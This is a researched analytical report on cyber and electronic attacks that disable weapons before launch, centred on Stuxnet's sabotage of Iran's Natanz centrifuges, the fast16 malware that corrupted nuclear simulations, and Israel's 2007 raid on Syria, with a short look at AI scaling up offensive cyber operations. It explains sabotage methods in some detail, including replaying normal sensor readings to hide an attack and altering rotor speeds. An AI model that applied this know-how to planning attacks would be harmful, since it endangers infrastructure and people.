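# Disabling Enemy Weapons by Cyber and Electronic Attack Before They Are Used: The Precedents and What They Imply for AI

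## What it means to disable a weapon before it is used

A modern weapon depends on many other systems. Engineers design it on computers, factories assemble it from parts made by other firms, radars and satellites find its targets, and radio or cable links carry the order to fire. An attacker who disrupts any of these can make the weapon useless without damaging it. Armed forces have jammed each other's radios and radars for most of a century, and since the 2000s some of them have also attacked through software. The best-known operation of this kind is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. More recent ones accompanied the American raid on Caracas in January 2026 and the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Iran and Venezuela are far weaker than the United States, and it is an open question whether AI could make such operations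 work against a state of comparable strength.

### Getting in, and having an effect

A *cyber attack* uses software to interfere with an enemy's computers or networks in order to disrupt, deceive or damage what they control. For example, a program might spin a factory's motors at the wrong speed while the operators' screens show normal readings. USSTRATCOM's *The Cyber Warfare Lexicon* (2009), a glossary from the American headquarters that commands the country's nuclear forces, classifies the possible effects by how much capacity the system loses and for how long. Degrading a system removes part of its capacity, disrupting it removes all of its capacity temporarily, and destroying it removes all of its capacity permanently. An attacker can also manipulate a system by leaving it running but making it serve the attacker's ends.

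*Electronic attack* is the use of radio energy to jam or deceive radars, radios and navigation receivers, as when an aircraft floods a radar's frequency with noise to hide the planes behind it. American doctrine now uses the term "electromagnetic attack", which also covers lasers, and missiles that home in on a radar's signal. Electronic attack overlaps with cyber attack because a radio signal can carry a false message or code into the computer connected to the antenna. In *Distinguishing Electromagnetic Attack from Offensive Cyberspace Actions*, a study for the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, Olson, Catudal and colleagues (2024) concluded that drawing a clean line between the two was infeasible, but they found a difference in reach. Transmitter power or line of sight usually confines a jammer to one area, while the reach of a cyber attack depends mostly on how the enemy has connected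 its systems.

Any such attack needs *access*, a working path into the target system through a network, a supplier, a human agent or a radio link. For example, a technician who carries an infected memory stick into a plant with no internet connection provides access. The attack also needs a *payload*, the part that produces the intended effect once the attacker is inside, such as code that makes a launch computer reject a valid order to fire. USSTRATCOM similarly distinguishes flaws that only let an attacker reach the critical part of a system from flaws that let the attacker damage it, and an attacker who has found the first kind may still lack the second.

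The payload also has to match the target. USSTRATCOM warned that a cyber weapon depends on its surroundings being what its makers expected. A Mark 84, a standard American bomb, explodes with the same force in a desert or a city. If the makers of a cyber weapon have misjudged the target's operating system or data link, the weapon will probably do nothing or have an unintended effect, and the enemy may discover it as a result. This is a large part of why the known operations look designed for specific targets.

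One purpose of such attacks is what militaries call *suppression of air defences*, which means keeping radars and anti-aircraft missiles from working while aircraft pass, by deception, jamming or bombs. Suppression can succeed completely even if its effect is temporary. For example, it would be enough to jam a coastal radar for the twenty minutes that bombers need to cross the shore.

*Left of launch* is the American term for acting against a missile before it is fired, for example by corrupting its guidance computer so that it never leaves the stand. (On a timeline that runs from left to right, everything before the launch is on the left.) The damage may not show until the missile is in flight. As chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Martin Dempsey announced a programme that would use "cyberwarfare, directed energy and electronic attack", according to a New York Times report quoted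 in C4ISRNET's *Joint Staff links cyber ops to countering air, missile threats* (2017). The Department of Defense's *Declaratory Policy, Concept of Operations, and Employment Guidelines for Left-of-Launch Capability* (2017), a report to Congress, allows for "kinetic or non-kinetic measures", so the term covers bombing a launcher as well as using malware. In wartime, lawful targets include missile factories and stores, launchers and firing positions, and command equipment. Before a war, any such action that amounted to a use of force would probably need the president's approval.

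### Four points at which a weapon can be stopped

A missile launch is the last link in a long chain of events, as the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has put it, and an attacker can target any earlier link. The known cases fall into four groups according to the point at which the weapon fails, which is not always where the attacker got in.

An attacker can act while the enemy is still developing or producing the weapon. Stuxnet, for example, damaged machines that Iran used to enrich uranium, from which it might have made a nuclear weapon. Iran had no such weapon at the time. At this stage the attacker rarely needs the effect to occur at a precise time, but the victim also has time to notice the problem and replace the damaged equipment.

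Most of the cases concern sensors and communications. The U.S. Army's 2022 operations manual states that commanders can slow an enemy's decisions by disrupting "sensors, communications, or data processing". These cases include Israel's 2007 air strike on a Syrian reactor (at least as the press has reported it), Russia's attack on a satellite communications network as it invaded Ukraine in 2022, the raid on Caracas, and the opening of the 2026 campaign against Iran. The defenders' missiles and guns could still fire, but the attackers aimed to keep the crews from seeing the attack coming or hearing from their commanders. The disruption had to work at a set hour.

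A later stage to attack is the orders and computers that launch the weapon. In June 2019, after President Trump called off an air strike on Iran, it emerged that the United States had instead used cyber attacks on Iranian weapons systems to keep Iran from launching missiles at American forces in the region. Lewis and Unal (2019), in *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems*, a commentary for the London institute Chatham House, described how malware might sit in a missile command system for months or years before it was triggered. An American plan from the 1980s targeted the same stage in Soviet nuclear command, on a far larger scale.

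The last chance comes in the first seconds of flight, when a fault in an engine or guidance system is most likely to show. If anyone sabotaged the North Korean missiles that failed between 2014 and 2017, those failures belong to this stage, even though the sabotage may have begun in a factory. Lewis and Unal recount that President George W. Bush had asked the military and the intelligence agencies to infiltrate North Korea's missile supply chain. A rocket that blows up after launch looks much the same whether the cause was sabotage or a bad weld.

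### Delaying, blinding and disarming

Where an attack lands is a separate matter from what it achieves, and here the cases differ more than the shared vocabulary suggests.

Sabotaging a weapons programme delays the enemy's weapon by months or years. Even a partial success is worth having, because if a tenth of the centrifuges break, the programme is that much slower. Stuxnet was an attack of this sort, as were the attacks on North Korea's tests, if they happened.

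Blinding an air defence for an hour requires less permanence but much better timing. The radar can recover once the aircraft have gone, but it is a serious problem if the crew switches to a backup radio in the fifth minute. An analyst quoted by The Washington Times (2025) made this point about electronic disruption before a launch, saying that even where it works at first, its effect over a longer fight is uncertain because the enemy adapts.

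A *disarming strike* is an attack meant to leave the enemy unable to retaliate with its main weapons, such as one that disabled all of a nuclear state's missile silos, bomber bases and missile submarines in a single night. It is difficult against a state with *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an enemy's first attack. A submarine hidden at sea provides this capability because it can survive the bombing of its home port. A disarming strike also has to meet a higher standard than sabotage or jamming, where stopping 95 weapons out of 100 would be a great success. In a nuclear war, the remaining five warheads could hit five cities.

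The attacker would also have to reach *nuclear command and control*, the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a government orders nuclear weapons to fire or keeps them from firing. The American system includes aircraft that relay the president's orders to submerged submarines. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that it consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. These have to keep working during and after an attack. For warning of an attack, the United States checks two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as radar and infrared satellites. An attacker who has learned to fool the radars would therefore still have to fool the satellites, and the methods that worked on the radars may not help.

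A disarming strike would matter most against a *peer state*, one whose military and technical strength is close to the attacker's. Here the term mainly means the United States, China and Russia in relation to one another. In a collection by the research firm NSI (2022), Admiral Charles Richard, then head of Strategic Command, spoke of "two peer adversaries" that could each escalate a conflict in any domain, anywhere in the world. Venezuela, Syria, North Korea and Iran are not peers of the states that attacked them or were said to have done so. As late as 2022, the foreword to the U.S. Army's manual acknowledged that American forces had never used their cyber and space capabilities against an opponent able to contest them.

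Almost every precedent is a case of delaying or blinding, and success at either is not evidence that disarming would work. The 2019 attack on Iran came somewhat closer to disarming because it targeted the ability to shoot, but disabling some launch systems for a time falls far short of removing a whole arsenal. Only the 1980s plan targeted a peer's weapons, and it was never tested in war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an AI-built cyber weapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure but would leave its nuclear deterrent intact. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that to gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, an attacker would have to undermine that power's ability to threaten retaliation at all. Researchers disagree about whether AI could do this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung,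 2026) describes both the fear that AI might find hidden submarines and mobile launchers and the political scientist James Fearon's doubt that even a superintelligence could beat the countermeasures.

### Why the evidence is uneven

Governments keep these operations secret because an enemy that learns of a flaw can repair it. The 2017 report to Congress on left of launch has a classified annex, and nearly all of the annex is blacked out in the copy that the Department of Defense released.

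These operations are secret, and leaks about them are unreliable because everyone involved has reasons to distort the truth. An attacker gains if the enemy merely doubts its own weapons, and a rumour can be enough to create that doubt. Lewis and Unal thought it unclear whether the reported attacks on North Korea had succeeded or were mainly a bluff, and added that for some purposes it hardly matters. A victim may deny an attack to save face, or claim one to excuse bad engineering. It may also never learn whether its missile failed because of a design flaw, an ordinary malfunction or sabotage.

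American officials have recently spoken more openly about cyber operations. After the Caracas raid, President Trump said that the city had lost power "due to a certain expertise that we have". After the first strikes on Iran, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, credited Cyber Command and Space Command with "disrupting and degrading and blinding Iran's ability to see, communicate, and respond". Williams (2026), in *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield*, reads these remarks as an emerging policy of publicising cyber operations that earlier governments would have concealed. The remarks show that the government claims a cyber role but not how large that role was, since Caine also called the operation "highly classified" and bombs were falling at the same time. Iran also shut down its own internet, which, as Williams points out, makes it hard for outsiders to tell an attack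 from a government shutdown.

Claims about the cases therefore need grading, and four grades are enough:

1. Recovered code or physical evidence that outsiders can examine.
2. An official statement on the record, from a named person or body.
3. Anonymous officials in established media.
4. Outside speculation, usually by analysts who reason backwards from what happened.

Grades apply to individual claims, so one operation can have several. Researchers have analyzed Stuxnet's code, so what the code does is grade 1, while much of the story of who ordered it is grade 3. The American cyber role at Caracas is grade 2. The claim that there was a hacking campaign against North Korean missiles is grade 3 at best, and the claim that hacking caused any particular missile failure is closer to grade 4. A claim with a low grade may still be true, and a president speaking on the record may be wrong or boasting.

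### From a few operations to many

Cyber weapons have been considered strategic instruments for decades, but states have used them almost entirely for tactical ends. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for the research institute RAND, gives three reasons: attackers could not predict the effects of their operations with confidence, their own secrecy rules hindered them, and they never had enough experts to run sophisticated attacks at scale. He expects AI to help most with the shortage of experts.

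There is good evidence that this shortage is easing. In tests by the security firm Irregular, reported by Just Security, the leading AI models scored near zero on expert-level hacking challenges until the middle of 2025 and reached 60 percent by late autumn. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI available in April 2026 gave people with no special training access to offensive skills. Participants in RAND's earlier study had gained no statistically significant benefit from AI help.

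In testimony to the US Senate in 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND described a possible future AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would allow a "splendid first cyber strike". In his example, the strike would disable the enemy's ability to retaliate by cyber means. Missiles in silos and submarines are harder targets, and an attacker would need more than skill at finding flaws. It would also need access to each system and a payload tailored to it. All the payloads would have to stay hidden until the same hour and then work together, against an opponent with capable engineers and its own AI. Could AI turn a few slow, tailored operations into many simultaneous ones against a peer state?

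## Sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment, 2005 to 2010

Stuxnet is by far the best documented of these slow, tailored operations. Researchers outside government have had its code since 2010, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that monitors nuclear programmes, visited the plant and counted its centrifuges during the attack. Experts can therefore compare what the attackers intended with what happened to the machines. Those who have done so still disagree about whether the attack achieved much.

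### How the Natanz plant worked

Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. At Natanz, in central Iran, engineers fed a gas called uranium hexafluoride into centrifuges, tall cylinders with rotors that spin about 63,000 times a minute and push the heavier uranium towards the wall. One centrifuge separates very little, so engineers pipe many together into a *cascade*, in which each stage passes its slightly enriched gas forward and depleted gas back. An Iranian cascade of the time had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages.

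*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) gives the fullest public account of the plant. Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, had analyzed Stuxnet's code in his laboratory. He reconstructed much of the plant's layout from footage that Iranian television had broadcast.

Iran's centrifuge, the IR-1, was a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen. Iran never got it to run reliably. Langner estimated that it reached at best half its theoretical performance, probably because Iran had lowered the gas pressure to spare the rotors. But Iran could make IR-1s faster than they broke, so it accepted constant breakage and compensated by building more of them.

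Iran's centrifuges kept breaking, so Iran kept enrichment going with what Langner calls the Cascade Protection System. Every centrifuge had a vibration sensor and three fast valves. When a rotor began to shake, the valves cut that centrifuge off from the cascade, and engineers could replace it while the others kept running. But if several centrifuges in one stage were cut off before anyone replaced them, gas backed up and the pressure rose above the near-vacuum the process needs. A moderate rise puts more gas into each rotor and strains it, and at about a tenth of atmospheric pressure the gas can turn solid. So Iran gave each stage an exhaust valve that vented the excess gas when the pressure passed a set limit.

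The European company Urenco had run basically the same centrifuge design with hardly any of this protective equipment. Langner compared the hall at Natanz to an intensive care unit and concluded that Iran could not have kept enriching without the protection system. This made the plant an attractive target, because all of it depended on one set of controllers and its operators were so used to losing centrifuges that a few more might not alarm them. Press photographs of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's 2008 visit show a control-room screen, which nobody had bothered to hide, with two centrifuges marked as shut off.

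### The pressure attack

Langner describes such an attack as working through three layers. The malware spreads through the IT layer, which is made up of ordinary computers and networks. Below that is the control system layer, the small dedicated computers (controllers) that open valves and set motor speeds. The third is the physical layer, where the damage happens. The physical weakness at Natanz was the rotors, which could break under too much gas pressure or at the wrong speed. Stuxnet's makers first tried to break them by raising the pressure.

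In 2007 someone uploaded a sample of this early version to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs. No antivirus company recognised it as malware for another six years. The early version infected the Siemens controllers that ran the protection system, each of which covered up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges.

Once installed, the code sat between the controller's legitimate program and the plant's sensors and valves. It usually passed every signal through unchanged. When a rare combination of conditions occurred in the plant, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so that the operators' screens and the automatic alarms indicated normal operation. Meanwhile, it shut the valves at the two ends of the cascade, where gas normally left, and let fresh gas keep flowing in. The exhaust valves should then have opened.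 They had their own pressure controllers, and Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the code miscalibrated the sensors so that those controllers treated any pressure as normal.

The attackers' code monitored the centrifuges and stopped the attack before the gas could solidify. Letting it continue would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges per controller at once, and Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. Langner infers that the attackers aimed to wear out the rotors so that they broke early, possibly some time after the attack had ended.

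Outsiders don't know whether this attack worked. It depended on so many details of the plant that a small change in layout could have made it ineffective, or crashed the controller and exposed the operation. Iran did later change the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades.

### The speed attack

In 2009 the attackers switched to the smaller controllers, one per cascade, that set the speed of the centrifuge motors. The new version of the malware still contained the pressure attack but no longer ran it. In one fifteen-minute run, it raised the rotors' target speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute. About a month later, in a fifty-minute run, it lowered the target speed almost to zero and then raised it again.

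Spinning a centrifuge rotor too fast strains it directly. Slowing it down is also harmful because the IR-1 normally runs above certain critical speeds at which the rotor vibrates, and the rotor may break each time it passes through them.

The numbers in the code are also the best evidence of what the target was. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that tracks Iran's nuclear programme, pointed out that the code returned the motors to 1,064 cycles per second after the slow-down. In 2008 an official from a government that followed the programme closely had given the institute the same figure as the IR-1's nominal frequency. The code's maximum, 1,410 cycles per second, is within the range at which the IR-1's aluminium rotor tube would fly apart.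 Albright and his colleagues doubted that the rotors reached either extreme, because the fifteen-minute speed-up probably ended before the motors reached the maximum, and the rotors may have lost less than a fifth of their speed in the slow-down.

Langner found the second attack simpler and cruder than the first. It suspended the controller's legitimate program instead of playing a recorded loop of normal readings, so the speed in the controller's memory stayed at its last normal value. Because rotor speed is constant in normal operation, the frozen value looked right. An experienced engineer could still have discovered that the controller's program had stopped for up to an hour, and anyone in the hall who took off their ear protection could have heard 164 centrifuges wind down and start up again.

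The IT layer led to the operation's discovery, though. Somebody had to bring the early version to Natanz on a portable engineering computer or a memory stick, but the 2009 version copied itself across local networks and from stick to stick. It used several flaws in Windows that Microsoft did not yet know about, and stolen digital certificates that let it pass as legitimate software. Contractors who worked at Natanz carried it on their laptops to other clients, and it eventually infected about 100,000 computers around the world. The early version had looked much like an ordinary Siemens project file, perhaps a pirated one, but the new version's rare exploits were bound to interest any antivirus researcher who came across it. VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, found it in 2010.

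Langner suggests that the attackers accepted that risk because they may have lost access to authorised staff's computers, or because other firms, which they could not reach, may have installed the drive system. He also speculates that new agencies had taken over the operation and were by then more interested in testing a new kind of weapon than in staying hidden. Loss of access is the less speculative explanation, since malware that nobody can carry in has to spread by itself. It also fits later reporting. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026), by the journalist Kim Zetter, a Dutch mole installed the first version at Natanz in the autumn of 2007.

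The attackers could not stop the malware once they had released it. It contained nothing that would disable the code on an infected controller, and it kept running without its command servers after Iran's telecommunications provider blocked them in August 2010.

### What broke, and what the plant produced

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Albright and colleagues inferred that the machines had broken. The plant had 8,692 IR-1 centrifuges installed at its peak in November 2009, and officials close to the IAEA had said that up to ten percent could fail each year in normal operation. At that rate, about 870 would fail in a year, so Iran replaced roughly as many centrifuges in a few months as would normally break in a bad year.

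The trouble was concentrated in one of the plant's modules, called A26, which held 18 cascades. Albright and colleagues tabulated their condition from the IAEA's quarterly reports:

| Report | Cascades enriching uranium | Under vacuum, usually spinning without gas | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| February 2010 | 6 | 0 or 1 | 11 |

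Six cascades were enriching in both November and February, so the eleven that Iran disconnected in between seem to have been mostly ones that were not enriching at the time. If Stuxnet reduced Iran's production in this module, most of the loss probably came earlier, between June and November 2009, when the number of working cascades halved. That roughly matches the date given by Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who said in November 2010 that "Westerners sent a virus" to the country's nuclear sites a year and several months before. Salehi claimed that Iran had caught it before it did any harm, but Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges".

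It is a fairly good inference that Stuxnet broke those 1,000 centrifuges, but other explanations remain possible. Iran may have assembled the centrifuges in A26 badly, although Albright and colleagues thought it would be odd for the second module to be worse than the first, and odder for the defects to take so long to show. They also could not confirm that Natanz used either of the two makes of motor power supply that Stuxnet checked for before it attacked. The neighbouring module, A24, showed no obvious damage. Three years later Langner still considered the outcome unclear, since no one had published how many controllers were infected, and he acknowledged that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had a completely different cause.

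The plant's output of enriched uranium is a better measure of its performance than the number of broken centrifuges, and it suggests that the attack was not crippling. Production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while the centrifuges were breaking, and stayed at the new level for many months. By November 2010 Iran was feeding gas to about 1,000 more centrifuges than at the previous count. That month it briefly stopped enrichment at the plant after widespread fluctuations, and gave no reason.

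Albright and colleagues gave two reasons why rising output did not show that the centrifuges were working properly. Output was still far below what the machines should have produced, and between February and August 2010 Iran had to use more gas for each kilogram of product. They attributed the rise to operators quickly replacing broken machines in the cascades that were enriching and leaving the rest for later. Iran had enough spare machines to do this. By Langner's count, it was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in reserve.

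The rise in the production rate during the winter of 2009 to 2010 is much stronger evidence for the sceptics than the growth of the stockpile, which they often cite. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that the stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. But a stockpile grows for as long as the plant produces anything, and most of those five years came after the attack.

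### Did it delay Iran?

Estimates of the delay vary widely. The Russian security firm Kaspersky Lab said that Stuxnet might have set Iran back by five years or more. Langner estimates two years, although he agrees that the attack did not destroy many centrifuges or significantly cut production. He thinks the attackers limited the damage deliberately. If they had destroyed every running centrifuge at once, Iran would have replaced them from its reserve, and the delay would have been no longer. Pakistan lost 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still built a nuclear bomb. Slow sabotage also left Iranian engineers unable to work out what was wrong, and might have made them doubt their own competence.

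That last effect is plausible but almost impossible to measure. Langner's evidence is that Pakistan went from nothing to successful enrichment in two years while Iran took more than ten, but most of Iran's delay came before Stuxnet. Khan had remarked in his 2004 confession on how little the Iranians had achieved in fifteen years. In a related argument, an analysis quoted in the Iran Times predicted that after the discovery Iran would no longer trust the foreign parts its smugglers bought, and would have to make more of them at home, slowly and to a lower standard.

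Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, took the opposite view in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013). She re-examined the IAEA's figures and found that the plant's performance had improved every year, including the period when the worm was supposed to be damaging it. She called the evidence of the worm's impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed. She also argued that the attack may have helped Iran. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* summarises her argument that Iran became more careful about protecting its facilities, while the outside world believed that the programme had suffered a major setback, "leaving Iran to progress quietly".

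Barzashka's figures are good evidence against the five-year claim. They are weaker evidence against the more modest claim that the plant would have grown faster without the worm, which she concedes might be true, writing that "Perhaps growth could have occurred at an even faster rate". The poor efficiency that Albright and colleagues noticed also supports the modest claim. The argument that Iran benefited overall is weaker, because it requires guessing how carefully Iran would have guarded its plant, and how worried other governments would have been, if no attack had taken place. Her conclusion also covers only the 2009 version, and no one has measured what the earlier pressure attack did.

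In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that the Stuxnet case supports the opposite of what many officials and commentators believed at the time, which was that the internet favours attackers over defenders and lets weak states threaten strong ones. Two of the most capable states in the world had attacked a weaker one with an extremely complicated weapon, and the result was at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself" (quoted by the Cato Institute).

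Lindsay pressed the point a year later in *A Cyber Disagreement*, a published exchange with Lucas Kello of Oxford. Kello had counted Stuxnet as evidence that "the virtual weapon" was creating a new range of harms between war and peace. Lindsay replied that Iran's defences had been poor, with default passwords and publicly known flaws left unrepaired, and that the attackers had still felt they needed years of reconnaissance and a very restrained payload. The operation needed secrecy to work, which limited how much damage it could do. Once the worm was out, security companies around the world analysed it and repaired the flaws at no charge to Iran.

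Langner agrees that the attackers showed restraint but treats this as a choice that another attacker need not make. He estimates that well over half of the development cost was spent on hiding the attack, and argues that an attacker who did not mind being discovered could do serious damage more cheaply, above all to power stations and chemical plants that use standard equipment. Lindsay seems right that when sabotage has to continue for years, doing more damage makes it harder to conceal. An attacker planning a single strike would need to stay hidden only until the strike, and could save the cost of disguising the damage afterwards.

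The inspection figures make a delay of some months much more plausible than one of years. Whatever time the attackers gained, the United States still saw reason to bomb Natanz in 2025.

### fast16 and the bomb simulations

While Stuxnet interfered with uranium production, another piece of malware from the same period seems to have interfered with the design of the bomb. *fast16* (2026), from SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security firm SentinelOne, describes a program whose components carry build dates from the summer of 2005. A copy had been on VirusTotal since 2017, but hardly any antivirus product flagged it. Zero Day reports that a SentinelOne researcher noticed it there in 2019 and couldn't work out what it did for years, until he and a colleague decided to use AI.

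The fast16 malware altered certain engineering programs as the computer loaded them into memory. The programs then ran as usual, except that some of their calculations came out slightly wrong. The malware also copied itself across the site's network, so that an engineer who doubted a result and repeated the calculation on another computer would get the same wrong answer. It would not spread to a computer that had any of 18 security products on it. These findings come from the code itself, so they are grade 1.

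SentinelLABS could not say for certain which programs the attackers were targeting, but it named three candidates, which engineers used to model crash tests, building structures and water flows. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis published in the following days, found that the code waited for a simulation to reach a certain stage and then began replacing the true results with false ones. The analysis could not identify the physical quantity involved, but offered a guess that the sabotage made some material look stronger than it was.

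In May, Symantec's *Fast16* identified the quantity as pressure and two of the programs as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, commercial packages for simulating crashes, explosions and the behaviour of materials. The malware lowered the pressure values only when the programs were simulating high explosives, and only once the simulated material had passed a density that uranium reaches when the explosives in an implosion bomb compress it. The evidence that someone wanted to spoil simulations of a nuclear weapon is about as firm as the analysis of old code can make it.

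Who made fast16 is a matter of inference. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked tools belonging to the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. The leak included a list of other hackers' software that NSA operators might find on a target's computer, with advice on when to back off. The advice for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on". The NSA evidently knew about fast16 and did not mind it. This suggests, but does not prove, that the agency or an ally made it. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls it "probably US in origin".

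The evidence that Iran was the target is also circumstantial. David Albright, who had led the count of broken centrifuges in 2010, told Zero Day that the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium all suggested Iran, though he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Academic publications show that people in Iran were using both programs in those years. But American intelligence assessed in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, two years before the build date on the malware. Israeli and German intelligence believed that Iran resumed it in 2005, and Albright thinks that a much reduced effort continued, mostly on computers. If the American assessment was right, Iran may have had little weapons work for fast16 to corrupt.

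However, Symantec found that the malware had tailored code for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and that the developers had added support for one older version after a newer one. Perhaps the engineers had gone back to the older version because they distrusted their results, and the attackers had found out and followed them. If so, the malware had a real victim and the attackers had a steady supply of intelligence about it, but this explanation is inferred from the order of rules in a file.

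The effect of the sabotage is the least understood part of the case, and no victim has ever described what happened. Albright expects that engineers saw their design fail on screen, changed it, saw it fail again, and lost time and morale over a problem that did not exist. Symantec was less sure how the false numbers would have misled them. The simulations might have made a working design appear to fail, made a flawed design appear to work, or only produced inconsistencies that an expert would spot.

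According to Zero Day, the makers of Stuxnet registered internet addresses for its command servers in November 2005, three months after the build date of fast16. SentinelLABS dates fast16 at least five years before Stuxnet, which is true if one counts to Stuxnet's discovery. If the same states were behind both, the two operations were parts of one campaign, aimed at different stages of the same weapon's development.

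### What the attackers needed

The dates in Zero Day show roughly how long Stuxnet took. The developers tested the sabotage in the United States in early 2006, and President George W. Bush authorised the operation after seeing the results. The malware reached Natanz in the autumn of 2007, about two years after the first visible preparation. The attack with a measurable effect came nearly two years later, in 2009, with the version that probably broke the 1,000 centrifuges.

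Stuxnet's cost is harder to establish. The Bush administration reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, but that money would also have paid for other things. Lindsay points out that the sum also leaves out everything the NSA, the CIA and Israel's Mossad already had in place.

The attackers knew the plant in great detail, including the layout of the cascades, the numbering of the pressure sensors and apparently the make of the motor power supplies. The IAEA did not know the make, even though its inspectors visited regularly. Langner argues that nobody could have learned all this by watching the plant's network traffic. He suspects that the planners drew on people who had earlier sabotaged the programme by selling Iran doctored equipment.

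The attackers also needed centrifuges to practise on. Changes in pressure and speed affect an empty centrifuge differently from one full of gas, so Langner concludes that they must have had a working cascade of IR-1s with real uranium hexafluoride in it. Hardly anyone but a state could obtain such a cascade.

Stuxnet became famous among security researchers for exploiting unknown flaws in Windows, but those flaws were in the IT layer and only helped it get in. At the control layer, according to Langner, the attackers exploited no unknown flaws. They used ordinary features of the Siemens equipment against the plant, which required understanding how the plant worked. Such features also stay exploitable for longer than bugs. Siemens took two years to fix one weakness in its engineering software, and several others were still unfixed when Langner wrote in 2013.

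The plant also stayed in the same halls throughout, which gave the attackers years to get the attack right. Iran did alter its cascades now and then, which could have spoiled the attack. The speed attack ran about once a month, so a run that broke only a few rotors did not set the attackers back as long as nobody noticed. When they gave up on the pressure attack, for whatever reason, they had time to write another.

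## Israel's strike on a Syrian reactor, 2007

On the night of 5 September 2007, around the time the first version of Stuxnet reached Natanz, eight Israeli fighters flew into Syria, destroyed a nearly finished nuclear reactor and flew home. Unlike the makers of Stuxnet, the crews had only one try. By Israel's account, Syria launched no missiles at them. Writers on cyber warfare often cite the raid as the first time an attacker hacked an air defence network to let bombers through. There is now very good evidence that the target was a reactor and that Israel bombed it, but the evidence for the hacking comes mostly from a few articles in one trade magazine, which rely on unnamed sources.

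### Finding the reactor

In late 2003 Libya gave up a nuclear programme that Israel had not known about, and Israeli intelligence went back through its files to see what else it had missed. According to an eight-page summary that Israel's military later declassified, Israel got its first information about foreign nuclear experts in Syria in late 2004 and discovered suspicious buildings in the eastern Deir ez-Zor region in April 2006 (Defense News, 2018). Satellite pictures could not show what was inside the main one, a plain square building near the Euphrates.

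*The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), a New Yorker article that draws on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials, describes how Israel found out about the reactor. In March 2007, agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, entered the Vienna home of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission while he was out and copied files from his computer. The files included roughly three dozen photographs from inside the building, showing North Korean workers and a reactor of a type that produces plutonium for bombs.

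Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President Bush to bomb the site. American intelligence agreed that it was a reactor but had found no plant for extracting the plutonium and no work on a warhead, and Bush preferred diplomacy. Olmert decided that Israel would act alone. It had to strike before Syria loaded the fuel, because bombing a running reactor could contaminate the Euphrates. It also had to strike before the secret leaked, because Syria might then put anti-aircraft missiles around the site. According to Ynet's *Israel confirms attacking Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007*, the cabinet stopped waiting in early September, after an American journalist asked the Israeli embassy in Washington about the reactor.

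### The night of the raid

Four F-15s and four F-16s left southern Israel at 10:30 p.m., according to the Israeli military's official account, *The Secret Operation Revealed a Decade Later* (2018). Other accounts put the take-off about an hour later, but the earlier time fits better with a four-hour mission that ended at 2:30 a.m.

The published routes differ more. Makovsky has the planes flying north along the Mediterranean coast, then east along the border between Syria and Turkey. The War Zone's *Israel Details Long Secret Raid On Syrian Nuclear Reactor* has them crossing Lebanon and nearly the full length of Syria, then leaving through Turkish airspace. They certainly flew close to Turkey or over it, because people there found the jets' discarded fuel tanks. Between 12:40 and 12:53 the pilots radioed a code word to report releasing their bombs, which weighed about 17 tons according to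 Makovsky and up to 24 according to others. The strike killed at least ten workers.

The next day Syria's state news agency announced that air defence units had confronted Israeli planes and driven them off after the planes dropped munitions on empty land. This is compatible with the Israeli claim that Syria launched no missiles, since Syria also had anti-aircraft guns. But Syria had an obvious motive to claim falsely that it had fought back, and nobody has produced evidence that it did. President Bashar al-Assad later told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building.

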